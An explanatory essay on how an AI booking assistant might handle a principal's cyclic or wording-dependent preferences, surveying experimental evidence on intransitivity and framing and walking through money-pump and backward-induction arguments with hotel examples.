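# AI Agents Acting for People with Cyclic or Wording-Dependent Preferences: Carrying Them Out or Correcting Them

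## What does it mean to act for someone with inconsistent preferences?

AI systems now choose, book and buy things for people. In economists' terms, the person is the principal and the AI system is the agent. The agent's job is simplest when the principal has a settled ranking of the options, because it then only has to learn the ranking and take the best option available. Some principals have no such ranking. They may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or choose differently between the same two options when the wording changes. The agent can act on these preferences as they are (execution), which can waste the principal's money, or first replace them with consistent ones (repair), which can leave it acting on a ranking the principal never held.

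### Three hotels, and then two more

Suppose a person has an AI assistant manage a hotel booking. The assistant has a record of the person's earlier choices between three hotels, A, B and C, with ten choices for each pair. The person chose A over B 8 times, B over C 7 times, and C over A 6 times. If the assistant treats the more frequent choice in each pair as the preference, it will infer that the person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each switch between bookings costs $5, which the person is willing to pay to move to a preferred hotel.

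This person need not be odd. Suppose A has the best room and the longest walk from the station, C has the plainest room and the shortest walk, and B is in between on both. When choosing between A and B, or between B and C, the person ignores a few extra minutes of walking and takes the better room. Between A and C, the extra walk is long enough to matter, so the person takes C. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study of whether such preferences are irrational, has a similar case with three academic posts. The candidate takes the more prestigious post when the salaries are $500 apart and the better-paid post when they are $1,000 apart.

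The record is weaker evidence for some of these preferences than for others. Someone who chose between C and A by tossing a coin would pick C at least six times in about 38% of runs of ten choices, and at least eight times in about 5%. Treating the more frequent choice as the preference is therefore a convention, and the preference for C over A is the one most likely to be noise.

The same person is also choosing between hotels X and Y, and X is cheaper. The website reports that 92% of guests at X were satisfied, against 97% at Y, and the person picks X. On another day, with nothing about the hotels changed, the website gives the share of dissatisfied guests, 8% at X and 3% at Y, and the person picks Y. A five-point gap looks small between 92 and 97 but large between 3 and 8. *Comparing two tiny giants or two huge dwarfs?* attributes this kind of reversal to "number size framing".

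### Preferences, cycles and frames

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person rates one thing against another. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices alone, but most economists did not follow. If preferences are just choices, an agent's record of a person's choices cannot be wrong about what they prefer, but if preferences are evaluations, the record is only evidence of them, because the person may have clicked in haste.

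A ≻ B means that the person prefers A to B. Preferences are transitive if A ≻ B and B ≻ C always imply A ≻ C, and intransitive otherwise. In a mild case, someone prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C, which is intransitive but not cyclic. A cycle is a more serious failure, in which strict preferences lead from an option back to itself, as in A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

A frame is a way of describing or presenting options that changes the choice but not the options. The person choosing between hotels X and Y breaks what decision theorists call description invariance, the rule that two descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice, though their preferences involve no cycle.

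Much of economics and AI represents what a person wants with a utility function u, which gives each option a number so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. No such function fits the three hotels. Preferring A to B and B to C requires u(A) > u(B) > u(C), but preferring C to A requires u(C) > u(A). Giving all three hotels the same number does not help, because that would mean the person does not care which hotel they get, and then they would not pay $5 to switch. With X and Y, the assistant could fit a separate function for each wording, but it could not fit a single function to the hotels themselves.

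An agent built to maximize the person's preferences therefore has no best option to choose. The usual rule permits an option only if the person prefers no other available option to it. When hotels A, B and C are all available, the person prefers another hotel to each of them, so the rule permits none. The assistant knows which hotel the person prefers in each pair, but those preferences don't determine which room to book.

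### One person's cycle and a group's

Cycles are better known from voting. Suppose three friends have the assistant book one hotel for all of them:

| | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Friend 1 | A, B, C |
| Friend 2 | B, C, A |
| Friend 3 | C, A, B |

Suppose an assistant is booking one of three hotels, A, B or C, for three friends. Friends 1 and 3 prefer A to B, friends 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and friends 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each friend's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. This makes the assistant's choice a question of fairness, because whichever hotel it books, two of the three friends would have preferred another. That question doesn't arise with a single traveller, since the same person gains and loses by whatever the assistant does. That person can also reconsider.

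The two kinds of cycle can still share a structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a shopper choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 beats box 2 on the red ball and ties with it on the others, box 2 beats box 3 on the green ball alone, and box 3 beats box 1 on the blue. The colours act roughly like the friends in the vote, and a shopper with consistent tastes in each colour ends up with a cycle over boxes. Methods from voting theory can therefore be useful for one person's choices. The likeness is limited, though, because a majority vote counts every voter equally, while a traveller need not give the room and the walk equal weight.

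If the traveller made the choices in ten rounds, with one choice from each pair per round, then a ranking that was consistent within each round but changed between rounds cannot explain the whole record. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so ten consistent rounds would produce at most 20 choices that follow the cycle. The record has 8 + 7 + 6 = 21, so the traveller's choices must have formed the full cycle in at least one round. But if any one of those 21 choices had gone the other way, ten consistent rankings could have accounted for the entire record.

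### What the agent could do

At least six responses are open to the assistant.

- It can follow each preference as it comes, comparing only the hotel it has booked with the one on offer, at the risk of paying for three switches and ending up back at the first hotel.
- It can plan ahead, working out where a series of switches would end before it makes any of them.
- It can choose at random by a rule, drawing A, B or C with chances that depend on how strongly the person prefers each hotel to each of the others.
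- It can adopt the nearest ordering, the consistent ranking that disagrees least with the record, which here is A over B over C and reverses only the 6-to-4 preference for C over A.
- It can act only on the undisputed part of the preferences, steering clear of a fourth hotel that the person ranks below the other three, say, while leaving the choice among A, B and C open.
- It can ask, showing the person the circle and waiting for a decision.

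Following, planning and randomizing are forms of execution, because the assistant takes the cycle as given and looks for a way to choose by it. Adopting the nearest consistent ordering is repair. An assistant that acts only on the undisputed preferences does neither, and one that asks the person leaves the decision to them.

Asking people what they want may often be the answer, but they are not especially good at telling an AI system. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar lotteries. One agent saw only a subject's choices and another saw only the subject's instructions, and both ran on the same language model. The agent that saw choices matched 74% of the subject's later decisions, compared with 71% for the agent that saw instructions.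 An agent needed to see only two choices to do as well as the one given instructions.

The gap was small on average, but it was largest for people who more often violated the standard theory of rational choice under risk, for instance by preferring a sure prize to a gamble and then switching to the gamble when both chances of winning were cut by the same proportion. That is awkward for an agent, which most needs reliable instructions from people with inconsistent preferences. But Ellis and Huang did not test specific questions, and "A or C, given that you can't have both the room and the short walk?" is surely easier to answer than a request to describe one's attitude to risk.

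Asking the person to choose between X and Y raises a further problem, because the wording of the question can affect the answer. The assistant can expect to hear X if it asks about satisfied guests and Y if it asks about dissatisfied guests. It could show both figures side by side, but it can't tell from the record which hotel the person would pick then. Following the preferences isn't neutral here either, because an assistant that books by whatever description it finds lets the website's writer choose the hotel.

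### Faithful to what?

Each of these responses could be called faithful to the principal, but in a different sense. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system might align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, or values. For most principals in most bookings, these lead to roughly the same choice, but when preferences are cyclic, several of them can lead to different choices. Three matter most in the hotel example: what the person chooses, what is good for the person, and what the person would endorse on reflection.

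An assistant that follows each preference as it comes is faithful to choice in the plainest sense, because at every step it does what the person usually did when facing that pair. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) separates two questions about such an agent: whether its recommendations are rational, and whether they match the person's own preferences. The paper considers a rational person, for whom one agent can meet both standards. No agent can meet both for the traveller, because matching the traveller's preference on every pair means choosing in a circle. An agent whose choices between pairs are consistent must therefore go against the traveller on at least one pair.

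An assistant that plans or randomizes can still claim, to some extent, to follow the person's choices, because it works from the recorded preferences and changes none of them. But it may refuse a switch that the person would have made. The usual defence is that refusing serves the person's interests, since paying $15 to get back to the same room is bad on almost any account of what is good for a person. Interests are much less help in deciding which room to book, because the traveller might benefit more from the comfort or from the shorter walk, and the record does not show which. The traveller's interests therefore give the assistant a good reason to stop the switching, but it needs a further argument to claim that A is really the best hotel for this traveller.

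The nearest ordering has two possible defences. The first relies only on the person's choices. If the agent must contradict the record of those choices somewhere, it should do so where the record is weakest. The second appeals to what Gabriel calls informed preferences, those the person would have if rational and well informed. Gabriel says that to find them, the agent has to apply "a corrective lens or filter" to the preferences it observes. Somebody has to choose that lens, and it is open to dispute whether the corrected ranking is still the person's own.

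*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that choices alone are not enough to guide an assistant, because preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful, or adapted to poor circumstances. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further, arguing that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of those things and not themselves the target. On this view, the assistant would do better to find out why the traveller switches from A to C than to count how often. If the reason is a bad knee, the cycle contains useful information that would be lost if the assistant rearranged the three hotels into the nearest consistent order.

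*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It asks Claude to attend to a principal's immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and wellbeing, among other things. The traveller's immediate desire might be to switch to C and the final goal a decent stay, but switching might not serve that goal. The document warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It also treats reliance on the model as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection.

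Whether reflection would always replace the cycle with an ordering that the agent could follow depends on whether a cycle is a mistake. Economists have traditionally held that it is, because they treat transitivity as a condition of rationality. Baumann (2022) argues in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* that transitivity is a constraint only in some cases. If that is right, the traveller could understand where all three comparisons lead and still stand by them.

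## How often are people's preferences cyclic or dependent on wording?

Most experiments on cyclic preferences use gambles, because an experimenter can change the prize and the chance of winning by exact amounts. In the best-known experiment, Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, had students choose between pairs of these five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
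|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students saw each prize as a number but each chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so they could not calculate the average payouts. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to take the better chance when choosing between a and e. The traveller likewise ignores small differences in the walk from the station but not large ones.

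Tversky wanted to know whether anyone had reliable cycles, not how common they were, so he selected subjects who seemed likely to have them. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and only the eight who showed signs of the expected pattern went on to the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair 20 times. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had a cycle in their majority choices, always in the expected direction.

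The cycles were less common when the gaps between the gambles were wider. When Tversky tested 36 other students in a single session, 13 showed the expected pattern with these gambles, but only 6 did when the gaps between the chances were twice as wide. If the traveller's cycle arises in this way, the assistant could try pointing out that the ignored minutes add up.

Pointing out small differences that people ignored might not correct everyone's cyclic preferences. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) fitted two models to Tversky's data and four replications. In the first model, people ignore differences below a threshold. In the second, they weigh every difference in prize against every difference in chance, but not in a way that gives each gamble a fixed value. The second model fit clearly better for about a fifth of participants, and these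 people have already taken the small differences into account.

### Cycles from regret

Regret could also produce cycles. In regret theory, a person choosing between two gambles compares what each would pay in every possible outcome, and a large difference counts for more than several small ones adding up to the same amount. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, tested this on 200 people. In one of their ten sets of gambles, the payout depended on which of 100 numbered tickets the subject had drawn:

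| | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| Likely win | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| Sure £4 | £4 | £4 | £4 |

Suppose that £4, £8 and £18 are worth 1, 1.7 and 3 units to someone, and that this person gives each difference a weight equal to its square. Multiplying by the number of tickets gives:

| Comparison | Weight for the first | Weight for the second |
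|---|---|---|
| Likely win or long shot | 30 × 1.7² = 86.7 | 30 × 1.3² = 50.7 |
| Sure £4 or likely win | 40 × 1² = 40 | 60 × 0.7² = 29.4 |
| Long shot or sure £4 | 30 × 2² = 120 | 70 × 1² = 70 |

The person prefers the first option in every row, so their preferences form a cycle. They prefer the long shot to the sure £4 because the gap between £18 and £4 is the largest in the set, and squaring gives it even more weight.

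For gambles like these, regret theory allows this cycle but not its reverse. Loomes and colleagues reasoned that if cycles were only mistakes, the two directions should be about equally common. They found cycles in 14% to 29% of answers, depending on the set. Of the 200 subjects, 98 cycled only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the opposite direction, 11 in both, and 72 never cycled.

But slips can also produce more cycles in one direction than the other, as the economists Sopher and Gigliotti pointed out in 1993. Suppose someone ranks the sure £4 first, the likely win second and the long shot last, but slips in 20% of choices between the long shot and the sure £4, and in 5% of choices between the other pairs. This person will show the predicted cycle by making only the common slip, which happens about 18% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.20). The opposite cycle requires both of the rare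 slips and will appear about 0.2% of the time. With the gambles above, Loomes and colleagues counted 16 predicted cycles and 2 opposite ones among 100 people, not far from these rates. They asked each question only once, so they could not measure how often people slipped.

*Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* reports four further experiments in which the lopsided pattern appeared again. Cycles were more common when subjects saw the options in a grid like the one above than when they read a separate description of each. A booking website's comparison table might encourage cycles that separate hotel pages would not. Regret is also a reason for the assistant to be careful about correcting cycles, because a traveller who minds missing out on a much better room has a real concern, even if it makes their preferences cyclic.

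### Can changing rankings look like a cycle?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that most apparent cycles could come from people whose rankings are always consistent but change from one occasion to another. Their example is a professor who meets a student at whichever of two places is nearer to that day's classroom. The professor's choices form a cycle when added up over the term, but each day they follow a ranking by distance.

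The same thing could happen with hotels if the traveller used each of the three friends' rankings (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B) on a third of trips. An assistant that looked only at which hotel in each pair ranked higher on most trips would infer a cycle that the traveller never had.

This explanation cannot account for every pattern of choices. A consistent ranking agrees with one or two of the three preferences in the cycle, so however the traveller mixes such rankings, the long-run shares for the three choices must add up to between 1 and 2. Decision theorists call these limits the triangle inequalities. The traveller's recorded shares add up to 2.1, which is above the upper limit.

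That is over the limit, but it is only weak evidence of a cyclic preference. If the traveller picked one of the three rankings at random before every choice, 20 of the 30 choices would follow the cycle on average, and about 43% of records would have 21 or more that did. A full cycle within one of the ten rounds doesn't prove a cyclic preference either, because a traveller who never has one can still produce such a round if their ranking changes between choices.

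Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight students. Six had shares outside the limits, but only one student's violation was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They then ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles at updated prices and two other sets. Two of the 54 resulting records clearly broke the limits, both from the same student, and chance alone could produce that many. In simulations with choice probabilities outside the limits, the test detected the violation about 77% of the time.

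### What data would settle it?

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for cycles was weak, but objected that totals cannot settle the question. In Birnbaum's main example, adapted here to hotels, two travellers each go through 100 rounds, choosing once from every pair of hotels in each round.

| | Changeable traveller | Cyclic traveller |
|---|---|---|
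| Rounds with A over B over C | 33 | 0 |
| Rounds with B over C over A | 34 | 0 |
| Rounds with C over A over B | 33 | 0 |
| Rounds with A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Rounds with B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |
| **Total choices of A over B** | 66 | 66 |
| **Total choices of B over C** | 67 | 66 |
| **Total choices of C over A** | 67 | 66 |

The two travellers' totals are almost the same and both satisfy the triangle inequalities, even though one traveller is consistent in every round and the other in none. Only the totals survive from Tversky's data, so nobody can now find out which traveller the students resembled.

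To tell real cycles from slips, an experimenter has to ask about each pair at least twice per round, with other questions in between, and keep each round's answers together. Birnbaum assumes that preferences stay fixed within a round and that people sometimes slip. Someone who slips 20% of the time on a pair will contradict themselves on 32% of repeats (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), so the experimenter can estimate the slip rate from the contradictions. People repeat real cycles much more often than accidental ones. If everyone slips on 10% of choices, a person with a consistent ranking will give the same cycle twice less than 1% of the time, while a person with a cyclic preference will do so about 53% of the time.

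Experimenters who made this check found little at first. *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty* looked for the cycles that regret would produce and found that very few people repeated one.

The hotel assistant should therefore record the date and circumstances of each choice, as well as the counts of 8, 7 and 6. If the traveller picks C mainly when carrying luggage, the assistant has no cycle to carry out or correct, and only needs to know whether the traveller will have luggage this time.

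### Stronger evidence for real cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, did ask every question twice. They designed sets of three gambles to encourage cycles and gave them to 100 students at the University of Warwick. The set with the most cycles had these options:

- a sure £10
- a two-thirds chance of £15, and otherwise £3
- a one-third chance of £27, and otherwise £5

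The most common pattern was to prefer the sure £10 to the £15 gamble, the £15 gamble to the £27 gamble, and the £27 gamble to the sure £10. In this set, 59% of answers formed a cycle in either direction. Across ten such sets, the average share of cyclic answers was 26.5%.

Changing rankings can't explain the 59% figure. If people pick a new consistent ranking for each choice, cycles can make up at most a third of rounds, a maximum they reach by using the traveller's three rankings equally often. Slips don't explain it well either, because 26 of the 100 students gave exactly the same cycle both times.

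Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, estimated how many students had a real cycle after allowing for slips. The estimate for the 59% set was about 51%, with a margin of error from 40% to 62%, but this is a rough figure because the model fitted that set poorly. Across all eleven sets tested, the estimates for the more common direction averaged 18%. Birnbaum, a sceptic about earlier claims of cycles, found convincing evidence of them in three of the eleven sets.

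Butler and Pogrebna also showed the students all three options at once. In pairwise choices from the same set, students had chosen the £27 gamble over the sure £10 129 times out of 200. In 97 of those 129 cases, they ranked the sure £10 above the £27 gamble when the £15 gamble was included. Butler and Pogrebna suggest that people attend to the size of the prize when comparing a gamble with a sure sum, but to the chances when they see all three options.

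If the traveller's attention shifts in this way between the room and the walk, showing all three hotels would produce a choice, but perhaps only because the longer list changed what the traveller focused on. Asking whether the room or the walk matters more on this trip would get closer to the source of the cycle.

No single mechanism is likely to explain every case. Day and Loomes (2010), in *Conflicting violations of transitivity and where they may lead us*, found that the same group of people showed preference cycles both in the direction regret theory predicts and in the opposite direction.

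### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

People can also rank two options differently depending on whether they are choosing between them or pricing them. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked subjects to choose between a bet with a better chance of winning and a bet with a larger prize, and later to price each. Those who chose the likelier bet often put a higher price on the other one, which psychologists call a preference reversal. With the tickets above, someone might choose the likely win over the long shot, but then ask £3.50 for the likely win and £5 for the long shot.

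Loomes and colleagues pointed out that this could be a preference cycle. Those prices imply that the person prefers the long shot to a sure £4, and a sure £4 to the likely win, but the person also chooses the likely win over the long shot. Slovic and Lichtenstein explain the pattern by treating pricing as a different mental task from choosing. People setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust from there, so a large prize leads them to set a higher price.

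If the second explanation is right, the contradiction should mostly disappear when people only make choices. Butler and Pogrebna included one set of gambles of the kind that usually produces reversals, and asked only for choices and rankings. 6% of the answers formed cycles, and only one student in 100 cycled both times. This is only one set, and Loomes and colleagues found more cycles among choices alone, but the result suggests that many reversals come from the pricing task. An assistant that asks "Which hotel do you want?" may therefore get a different ranking from one that asks "What is the most you would pay for each?", even from a traveller whose choices never cycle.

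### How much does wording matter?

The classic demonstration is a problem that Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, in which subjects chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first. Another group read about the same programmes, but was told that 400 people would die under the first, and that the second had a one-third chance of nobody dying and a two-thirds chance of all 600 dying. Only 22% of this group chose the first.

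Each group read only one version, so Tversky and Kahneman did not observe anyone reversing a choice. But if the two groups were alike, a gap of 50 percentage points means that at least half of the people would have chosen differently with the other wording. The two versions may not be quite equivalent, since "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean at least 200.

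The effect has replicated well, though at a smaller size. In 2014 Klein and colleagues repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 groups for the Many Labs project. They measured an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, about half the original. When the two programmes are about equally popular, the share of people choosing a given programme differs by a little over 25 percentage points between the two wordings. At least a quarter of people would therefore switch programmes if they saw the other wording.

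A 2018 meta-analysis by Steiger and Kühberger found very similar results. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they estimated an effect of 0.52 in older studies of risky choices and 0.56 in studies published in 2016. The effect size varied with how the experimenters changed the wording, so these averages don't show how many travellers would switch between hotels X and Y.

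### How common are real cycles?

How often people's preferences are cyclic depends heavily on who is choosing and what they are offered. Ranyard and colleagues summarize earlier Bayesian tests of data from replications of Tversky's experiment. For about a quarter of participants, these tests found strong evidence against the idea that people choose using rankings that may change but never contain a cycle. Using the more conventional test, Ranyard and colleagues count clear violations for only 9% of participants across three studies. Both Tversky and one of the replicators had selected subjects who seemed likely to cycle, so even the lower figure may be too high for people in general.

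Regenwetter and colleagues tested unscreened students, who are a better guide to everyday choices. In rounds with Tversky's gambles, about 11% of the possible sets of three gambles formed a cycle. The figure was just under 3% for another group of gambles, which had sandwiches, coffees, film rentals, books or CDs as prizes. Tossing a coin for every choice would give 25%. These counts include slips and changes of mind, so real cycles must be rarer still.

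Choosing a hotel is more like choosing a coffee than choosing between cash gambles, so most travellers probably won't have a real cycle in their preferences. A cycle is more likely for the traveller choosing between A, B and C, because each step from one hotel to the next offers a better room for only a slightly longer walk. An assistant that finds a cycle in ten choices per pair should still suspect noise or changed circumstances first. It has more reason to expect wording to affect a choice than to expect a real cycle, at least when the two hotels are closely matched.

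The absence of cycles doesn't prove that someone has a settled ranking either. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that people who choose by partly random procedures can look consistent most of the time. Even someone who tossed a coin for each pairwise choice among three options would produce a cycle only a quarter of the time.

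## How does following a cycle cost the principal money?

Suppose the traveller has a room at hotel A, and the assistant accepts any switch to a hotel that the traveller prefers to the current one. An exploiter who can supply all three rooms makes three offers:

| Offer | Preference the assistant follows | Hotel booked afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| C in place of A | C over A | C | $5 |
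| B in place of C | B over C | B | $10 |
| A in place of B | A over B | A | $15 |

The traveller is back at A and $15 poorer, and the exploiter can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

The principal can lose money this way even if no one is trying to exploit them. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty imagines a kindly ice-cream seller who only wants customers to have the flavour they like, and lets them name the fee. If the $5 is an ordinary change fee, and a booking site happens to promote C on Monday, B on Tuesday and A on Wednesday, the assistant will complete the cycle without anyone having planned it.

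### A pump made of words

With hotels X and Y, two offers are enough to cost the traveller money. Suppose the traveller has booked Y and would again pay $5 to move to whichever hotel they prefer. The exploiter describes the hotels by their satisfied guests and offers X, and the assistant switches. The exploiter then describes them by their dissatisfied guests and offers Y, and the assistant switches back. The refund for moving to the cheaper X cancels the extra charge for returning to Y, so the traveller ends up with the original booking and $10 less.

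This only works on an assistant that predicts what the traveller would choose from whatever description it is given. The risk doesn't depend on an experiment showing that people fall for the whole scheme, but one recorded conversation comes close. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with a student who had three times chosen a safe bet over a risky one, but had valued the risky bet at 550 points and the safe one at 400. Lichtenstein talked him through three trades. He bought the risky bet for 550 points, swapped it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and sold the safe bet back for 401. He ended up with neither bet and 149 fewer points. Between trades, Lichtenstein had changed the question from what a bet was worth to which one he would rather have.

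The student noticed that he was losing before the cycle of trades was complete ("I'm losing money"), but he found it much harder to say what he would change. To stop the losses by changing his price for the risky bet, he would have had to value it at 399 points or less, which he thought was too low, and he still preferred to play the safe one.

### What the pump depends on

The traveller loses money only if they are willing to pay something for a hotel they prefer. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends this willingness as part of having a preference, because anyone who prefers one option to another prefers it by some margin, so a small enough charge won't reverse the preference. The exploiter doesn't need to charge for every switch. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020), only the last switch carries a fee, and the victim still ends up paying for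 the option they started with.

A short online post, *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, describes an exception to the argument that following a cycle costs money. An agent might choose A over B every time, yet refuse to pay even the smallest amount anyone could charge for the switch. It would go round the cycle only for free, and so lose nothing. The exception doesn't apply to a traveller who pays $5 a switch.

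The preferences also have to stay put. If moving to C made the traveller fond of C, the second offer would fail.

Finally, for the loss to occur, the assistant has to judge each offer as if it were the last. Considering all the hotels at the start is not enough to avoid the loss. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers an agent that pursues a target without asking whether it will stick to that target later. The assistant might aim for B, which is as defensible as any other hotel in the cycle, and make two switches to get there. It is then offered A for another $5. Only A and B are now available and the traveller prefers A, so the assistant takes it.

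### Planning backward from the last offer

The assistant can do better if it knows which offers are coming and predicts its own responses to them. Decision theorists call the method backward induction, because it starts with the last choice and works back to the first. Here is how it goes in the standard pump, where a refusal ends the offers:

- **Third offer.** The assistant would have B and have paid $10. It would pay another $5 for A, so reaching this offer means ending with A at a cost of $15.
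- **Second offer.** The assistant would have C and have paid $5. Accepting B would lead on to A at $15, while refusing would keep C at $5. The traveller prefers C to A even when C costs more, so the assistant would refuse.
- **First offer.** Accepting therefore leads to C at $5, and refusing keeps A for nothing. The traveller would pay $5 for C, so the assistant accepts.

It switches once and stops, leaving the traveller in C. The traveller has paid $5 for a hotel they prefer to the original one, so this is no longer a money pump.

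The result does look arbitrary, though, because the final hotel depends on which one was booked first. If the traveller had started with B, and the exploiter had offered A, then C, then B, the same reasoning would have left the traveller at A. Starting with C would have led to B. The planning assistant always pays for one switch.

### An exploiter who asks again

In the standard money pump, refusing an offer protects the assistant because the exploiter then gives up. In Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight*, the exploiter still has only three offers but repeats any that the assistant refuses.

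The assistant will accept any third offer, because the exploiter always offers a hotel that the traveller prefers to the current one. Suppose the assistant accepted C at the first offer and is now offered B. If it accepts, it will end with A for a total of $15, and if it refuses, it will end with B for $10. The traveller would pay the extra $5 to have A instead of B, so the assistant accepts. If it had refused the first offer, its choice at the second would have been between ending with B for $10 and ending with C for $5, and it would have chosen to end with B.

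So at the first offer, accepting leads to room A after paying $15, and refusing leads to room B after paying $10. The assistant foresees every step. It accepts, makes all three switches, and pays $15 to get the traveller's own room back. Refusing would not have kept A for free, because the assistant would have given A up later, as it correctly predicts.

This reasoning has a weakness. To decide on the first offer, the assistant has to predict what it would do after refusing it, and by its own calculation refusing is a mistake. It is unclear why an agent that has just made a mistake should trust itself to choose well next time. *Money-Pump Arguments* shows that this doubt matters, because an assistant that expected to blunder after accepting the first offer, and so to be left with C, would compare C with B and refuse.

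Dougherty avoids the problem with a pump that needs no predictions. Suppose the traveller has three trips coming up, with a night booked at each of the three hotels. The exploiter offers to swap a night at A for one at C, then a night at C for one at B, then a night at B for one at A, charging $5 for each swap. By the traveller's preferences, each swap is an improvement whether or not the assistant makes the others. After all three, the traveller has the same three nights and $15 less. Dougherty admits that this version works on fewer people. It fails if the traveller likes variety, so that the value of a night at C depends on whether one is already booked, or if making one swap affects whether the assistant makes the next.

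### The upfront pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's solution is to reverse the order of the offers and have every acceptance end the process. The traveller again starts with A, and this time the two switches are free:

| Offer | If the assistant accepts | If the assistant refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It keeps A and pays $5 | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | It switches to B | It gets offer 3 |
| 3 | It switches to C | It keeps A for free |

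On its own, the first offer looks absurd, since the assistant would be paying for the room it already has. It makes more sense when we work backward from the last offer.

At offer 3, the choice is between C and A, and the traveller prefers C. The assistant would switch.

At offer 2, the assistant can accept B now, or refuse and end up with C. The traveller prefers B to C, so the assistant would accept B.

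At offer 1, the assistant can pay $5 to keep A, or refuse and end up with B. It pays because the traveller prefers A to B by at least $5.

The assistant could have kept A at no cost by refusing all three offers. It can recognize this, but it also predicts that it would accept at least one, so it pays $5 to prevent itself from switching later. On a booking site, the $5 might look like an ordinary fee for locking in a reservation.

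The doubt about trusting oneself after a mistake does not arise here, because the assistant never has to predict how it would behave after making one. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue by contradiction. Suppose it were rational to refuse offer 1. The assistant would then reach offer 2 without having made a mistake. If refusing offer 2 were also rational, the assistant would expect to take C at offer 3. But it could have had B, which the traveller prefers to C, so refusing offer 2 cannot be rational. The assistant would therefore take B at offer 2. That makes refusing offer 1 a mistake, since the traveller would rather pay $5 and have A than have B.

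A longer list of offers makes the loss larger. If the free room at A comes last, the offer before it could be C for $5, the one before that B for $10, then A for $15, C for $20, and so on. The traveller will pay $5 more for each offer than for the one after it. With 30 offers, the first is A for $150, and an assistant that plans backward will take it. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz use one-cent steps and reach a loss of a little over $1,000,000. They have to assume that the preferences hold at any price, which is hard to believe of a hotel guest at a million dollars, though less so at $150.

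Backward planning can also make the assistant turn down free money. In an earlier scheme of Rabinowicz's, adapted here to the hotels, the exploiter offers free switches from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A with a $3 credit. A refusal ends the offers. The assistant would refuse the last switch, because the traveller prefers C to A by more than $3. It would therefore refuse the second, which would leave the traveller with C instead of the preferred B, and the first, which would leave the traveller with B instead of the preferred A. The traveller keeps A and loses nothing, but accepting all three switches would have left them with A and $3.

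These results assume that the assistant can't commit at the start to refusing every offer. They also don't settle whether the traveller's preferences are irrational. Rabinowicz, who devised the first money pump that works against an agent who plans ahead, doubts that being exploitable is enough to show that someone's preferences are irrational. Either way, the loss is a reason for concern for whoever is paying.

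### Losses in the laboratory

Experimenters have made people lose money this way, but mostly by forcing them to trade. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, asked subjects both to choose between bets and to price them. When a subject's prices contradicted their choices, the rules made them trade around the resulting cycle at a loss. Subjects who faced the same bets again quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they applied what they had learned to new bets (reviewed in Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007, *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*).

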